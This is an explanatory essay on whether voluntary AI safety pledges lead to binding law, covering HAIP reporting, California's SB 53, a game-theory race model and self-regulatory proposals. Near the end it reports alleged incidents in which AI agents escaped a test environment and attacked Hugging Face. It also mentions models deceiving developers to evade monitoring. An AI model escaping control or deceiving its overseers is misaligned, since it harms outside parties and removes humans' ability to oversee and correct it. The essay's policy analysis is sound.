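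Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, looked at why organisations took part in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. They interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants (seven Japanese companies and four American ones). Some companies wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, while others wrote mainly for business customers or the public. Several had mostly reorganised information that was already public, so their reports cannot have told outsiders much that was new.

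When the three researchers showed a sample ranking to a meeting of participants and officials in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's blog, they argued that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part. The objection has some force, because a company that admits a weakness might rank below one that hides it, and a company that files nothing would not appear at all. Wang and colleagues' method largely avoids the second problem by starting from a list of signatories and giving a zero to those that disclose nothing. But if nobody may compare the reports, companies have little to fear from filing a weak one, and peer comparison loses most of its effect. Ema and colleagues concluded that the framework should give organisations credit for being open, and that external audits might be better handled outside it.

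Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They too found the process useful to participants, and thought that business customers could use the reports to compare suppliers. But they found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify".

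One reason was that many of the questions asked, in effect, whether an organisation did something, so companies confirmed that they had a privacy policy and said little about how it worked. Most reports did not clearly separate what an organisation was already doing from what it planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show whether the programmes worked.

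The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on a single model. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change after filing. Some leading model developers, which had the most capacity to give detailed answers, pointed to their published policies and remained vague about how those policies worked in practice.

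Bogen and colleagues noticed that a company with strong practices gains little from a report if readers cannot see that it is better than its rivals, while a company with weak practices has reason to oppose any change that would make the difference visible. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped develop the framework filed a report. The researchers recommended more structured questions, some quantitative measures and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. They also suggested that governments and large customers could favour organisations with good reports when awarding contracts, which would add a form of indirect enforcement to the pressure of publicity.

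### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, covers AI agents, and is simpler for small firms. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written explanation. The tick-boxes address part of the Brookings criticism by letting readers count how many organisations report a given practice.

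The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* gives the first results. Of 31 organisations that filed between June and September, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to cover the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. Readers can see that six of the 26 reported no specific practices for identifying the risks, but they still have to trust that the other twenty do what they reported.

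The new version also has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer could describe its red-teaming in detail without saying whether the testers were looking for biased answers or help with biological weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, accept that the new version improves on the first and invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

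Companies seem to be selective when they can choose which risks to mention. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed. A company may also manage a risk that it never mentions.

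By the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to file a report under version 2.0. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. By September, 31 reports had been filed, so at least 20 of the organisations that had promised a report had not yet filed one. They had not necessarily broken their promise, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and had only encouraged organisations to file by 1 September to be included in its next analytical review.

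That review has not appeared. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, described it as forthcoming and said the cut-off for reports had moved to 15 January 2027. So far the OECD's site has carried two blog posts on the new reports, both based on what organisations say about themselves.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to climate disclosure, which also began with inconsistent reports that nobody could compare. Saeri and colleagues describe how a common framework gradually made those reports useful to researchers and regulators. But the change in behaviour they cite came after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, which those companies then cut by about 8% relative to European peers.

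## Whether pledges lead to binding law or take its place

AI pledges could become compulsory, as voluntary emissions reporting did in Britain, or they could give governments an excuse not to legislate. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Ee and O'Brien wrote for the research organisation GovAI in 2023, said it remained to be seen whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

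### Pledges as a first draft of the law

Legislatures know less about frontier AI than the companies they want to regulate, and pledges let them observe a practice before requiring it. Once several developers have published safety frameworks, legislators know that publishing one is feasible, roughly what a framework contains, and where companies tend to be vague. Developers that already comply have less reason to fight a law, and may welcome one that imposes the same requirements on their rivals. Pasqua's "living laboratory" rests on this idea. Habuka and Socol de la Osa apply it internationally, seeing the Hiroshima Code as a common base for national rules.

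For example, a later pledge filled a gap in how the White House commitments treated test results, and a statute then addressed the same issue. Ee and O'Brien noted that those commitments required red-teaming but did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release a model, or even whether senior staff had to see them. The Seoul commitments, made ten months after the White House ones, asked companies to set risk thresholds and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy.

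### Pledges as a substitute for law

Critics point out that a signing ceremony lets a government announce progress without a vote, while the companies keep control of their promises. The FTC set a discouraging precedent when it chose to police privacy policies instead of pressing Congress for a privacy law.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives reasons to think that pledges are a poor replacement for binding law. Tony Rost rated six ways of governing AI against six requirements from political theory. He rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers as failing on four: legitimacy, accountability, institutional resilience and "non-domination", which depends on whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it. When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, for example, nobody outside the company could demand a justification or impose a consequence. Rost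 acknowledges that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required, but competition tends to erode that spending because rivals can undercut it.

Rost rated the EU AI Act higher than the voluntary commitments on all six requirements, but not strong on any of them, partly because it relies heavily on companies assessing themselves. These are one person's judgements, and Rost accepts that the commitments may have done badly because the systems they cover are so capable, not just because they are voluntary. The ratings cover how well pledges govern AI, not whether they have delayed any law.

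### Self-regulation with a federal backstop

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, argues that self-regulation may last because Congress is slow and divided, recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and federal AI policy changes with each president. It concludes that soft law will do much of the governing in the near term and should therefore have better institutions.

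The article proposes self-regulatory organisations that write enforceable rulebooks, audit their members and punish violations. An organisation could expel a member, withdraw its certificate or limit its access to a market. The federal government would support these organisations by linking its purchasing to their benchmarks, and Congress could later write successful rules into statute.

FINRA, a familiar example from finance, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong. No law requires an AI developer to join a similar body, so a company facing an expensive penalty could leave. Government purchasing requirements would help, but only with companies that value federal contracts more than the freedom to ignore the rules.

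The article identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit. If the leading developers agreed to shut a rival out of the market, a court would have reason to suspect that they were protecting themselves rather than the public. The article recommends transparent procedures, due process for accused members and careful limits on the information that competitors share.

It also suggests that later federal legislation could override state rules that conflict or go too far. Self-regulation would then take the place of some binding law, even if Congress wrote the best parts of it into statute.

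### A model of a race between developers

Game theory gives some support to the idea that commitments need sanctions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers to dominate a market. In each round, a developer can act safely, which lowers its payoff by *c*, or act unsafely, which avoids that loss and raises its speed from 1 to *s*.

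The developers divide a market benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever first completes *W* steps wins a much larger prize, *B*, which they share if they finish together. However, a developer that has cut corners loses everything with probability *p*. The average payoffs per round are:

- if both are safe, each gets *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c*;
- if both are unsafe, each gets (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2);
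- if only one is unsafe, it gets (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)), while the safe one gets *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*.

In one illustration, the researchers set *b* at 4, *c* at 1, *s* at 1.5, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000. If the probability of disaster is 50%, a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

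A developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. With this value of *s*, this conflict arises when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers who copy their more successful peers end up acting safely. Below it, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. At 10%, for instance, the two unsafe developers would get 69.3 each.

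A regulator that punished all unsafe development would therefore make the developers worse off when the risk was low. To avoid this, it would need to know the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology. In Han and colleagues' model, developers instead choose whether to commit to acting safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and each gives up a small part of its payoff to make it. A developer that declines can take risks without punishment, but one that commits and then cheats can be slowed down by the other developer or by an outside institution, such as the EU.

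Developers in the model follow one of five strategies. Some act safely without committing, some openly refuse to commit and take risks, and some commit and then cheat. The rest commit and keep their word. Some of these punish cheats, and others don't because punishing would slow them down too.

Developers that keep their word also protect themselves by acting unsafely when the other side refuses to commit. At a 50% risk of disaster, this lowers the refusing company's expected payoff from 76.2 to 38.5, which is less than the 51 it would get from mutual safety, before subtracting the cost of committing. A company that committed and then cheated would still get 76.2 if nobody punished it. In one scenario, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, leaving the punisher faster. Han and colleagues found that commitments backed by sanctions led to socially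 beneficial outcomes across all the short races they considered.

The White House commitments lacked the two features that make this work, since they carried no sanction and a company's promise did not depend on whether its rivals made one. The model also assumes that partners notice cheating, which is often difficult with AI. It therefore supports the self-regulatory bodies proposed in *Governing AI Without Agencies* much better than it supports ordinary pledges.

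A further problem with using the model to warn against over-regulation is that its payoffs include only what the developers gain and lose, so a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If the payoffs also included harm to the public, unsafe development would be worthwhile in fewer cases.

### How SB 53 makes a company's promises binding

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a pledge becoming law. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

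Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Qualifying incidents include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover, among other things, risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

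The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Secondary accounts disagree about the maximum, probably because it changed during the bill's passage. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a reduction from $10 million among the amendments.

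Enforcing SB 53 avoids some of the obstacles that an FTC case over a broken pledge would face. If a developer fails to follow its framework, the attorney general does not have to show that customers relied on the framework or cared about it. A company that included a bounty programme for dangerous flaws in its framework but never set one up could face a penalty. SB 53 would not apply if the company had promised the programme only at the White House. The law also omits most of the White House commitments on watermarking, bias and social benefits.

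### Who writes the standard, and who checks it

The main objection to SB 53 is that each company still writes its own standard. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not set a maximum level of risk. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies had similar freedom under the Seoul commitments.

Nobody systematically verifies compliance either. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, the bill once would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not specify how much those assessors must check.

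Defenders can reply that legislators do not know enough to write detailed safety rules for such fast-changing technology. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature describes using industry expertise while protecting consumers, and calls whistleblower protection a key instrument of transparency. The law accordingly prohibits developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general about violations or serious dangers, since employees can see things that never appear in a public report. A company that lies about its framework now also risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation.

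This is a good answer to the worry that companies will lie, but a weaker one to the worry that they will promise too little. A developer with a vague framework can comply without doing much, and most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues evaluated scored poorly. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, although a company could commit several violations.

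### Did the pledges cause the law?

California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. This is strong evidence that legislators borrowed from what companies were doing, but it does not show that the Seoul commitments caused legislators to act. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and a California senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, also before Seoul.

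Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the earlier bill would have required annual audits by independent assessors, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Some California legislators had wanted to go further than the companies' own practices, but the state ended up with a law much closer to those practices. The companies' frameworks may have made SB 53 easier to pass, but they may also have made it easier to settle for a weaker law than SB 1047.

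New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety practices, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on them either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign and still has to comply with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code also calls for developers of the riskiest models to have a safety framework, drawing on the same practice as the Seoul commitments. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the pledges to governments discussed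 here, so those pledges could have influenced its details but not the original decision to legislate.

### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on red-teaming reports, then issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, which made federal review of frontier models voluntary and ruled out licensing. The unpublished review arrangement and the Joint Commitment followed in August and September.

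Companies described the White House commitments as something to follow until binding rules arrived. Three years later, the federal government was arranging more voluntary commitments. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the precursor view, in which pledges naturally develop into law.

The Trump administration's voluntary arrangements with AI companies are weak evidence that pledges prevented a law. The administration had already made clear that it did not want to burden the industry, so the arrangements look more like a result of that position than its cause. They may still help to sustain it, since an official facing demands for licensing can point to the companies' signatures. To show that pledges blocked a law, critics would need more direct evidence, such as legislators dropping a bill because companies had made a commitment.

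The September agreement also falls short of the self-regulatory bodies proposed in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, because it has no penalty for a company that ignores it.

SB 53 shows on a small scale how state law could penalize a developer for breaking a pledge. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose standards for reporting safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to do so, it violates California law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

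### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

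The complaint alleges that OpenAI was deceptive, partly because it assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. These assurances were claims about OpenAI's existing practices, not promises about the future. The complaint's opening allegations do not rely on the White House or Seoul commitments. They also accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but breaking a private policy would not by itself mislead people who didn't know about it.

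The nuisance claim alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. This claim does not depend on a promise, so the state could make the same argument against a company that had never said anything about safety.

OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

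The investigation has already revealed information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general still accuses OpenAI of withholding details, so what happened remains unsettled even after a subpoena.

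SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report many of those incidents. The law generally counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. One California State Assembly amendment had narrowed some categories of incident to those that caused harm.

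If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the violations. The civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

Four campaign groups brought a separate case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the dangers of the companies' systems rather than broken pledges. It quotes their executives' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that they knew the risks. A company that speaks openly about danger may therefore give plaintiffs better evidence than one that says little.
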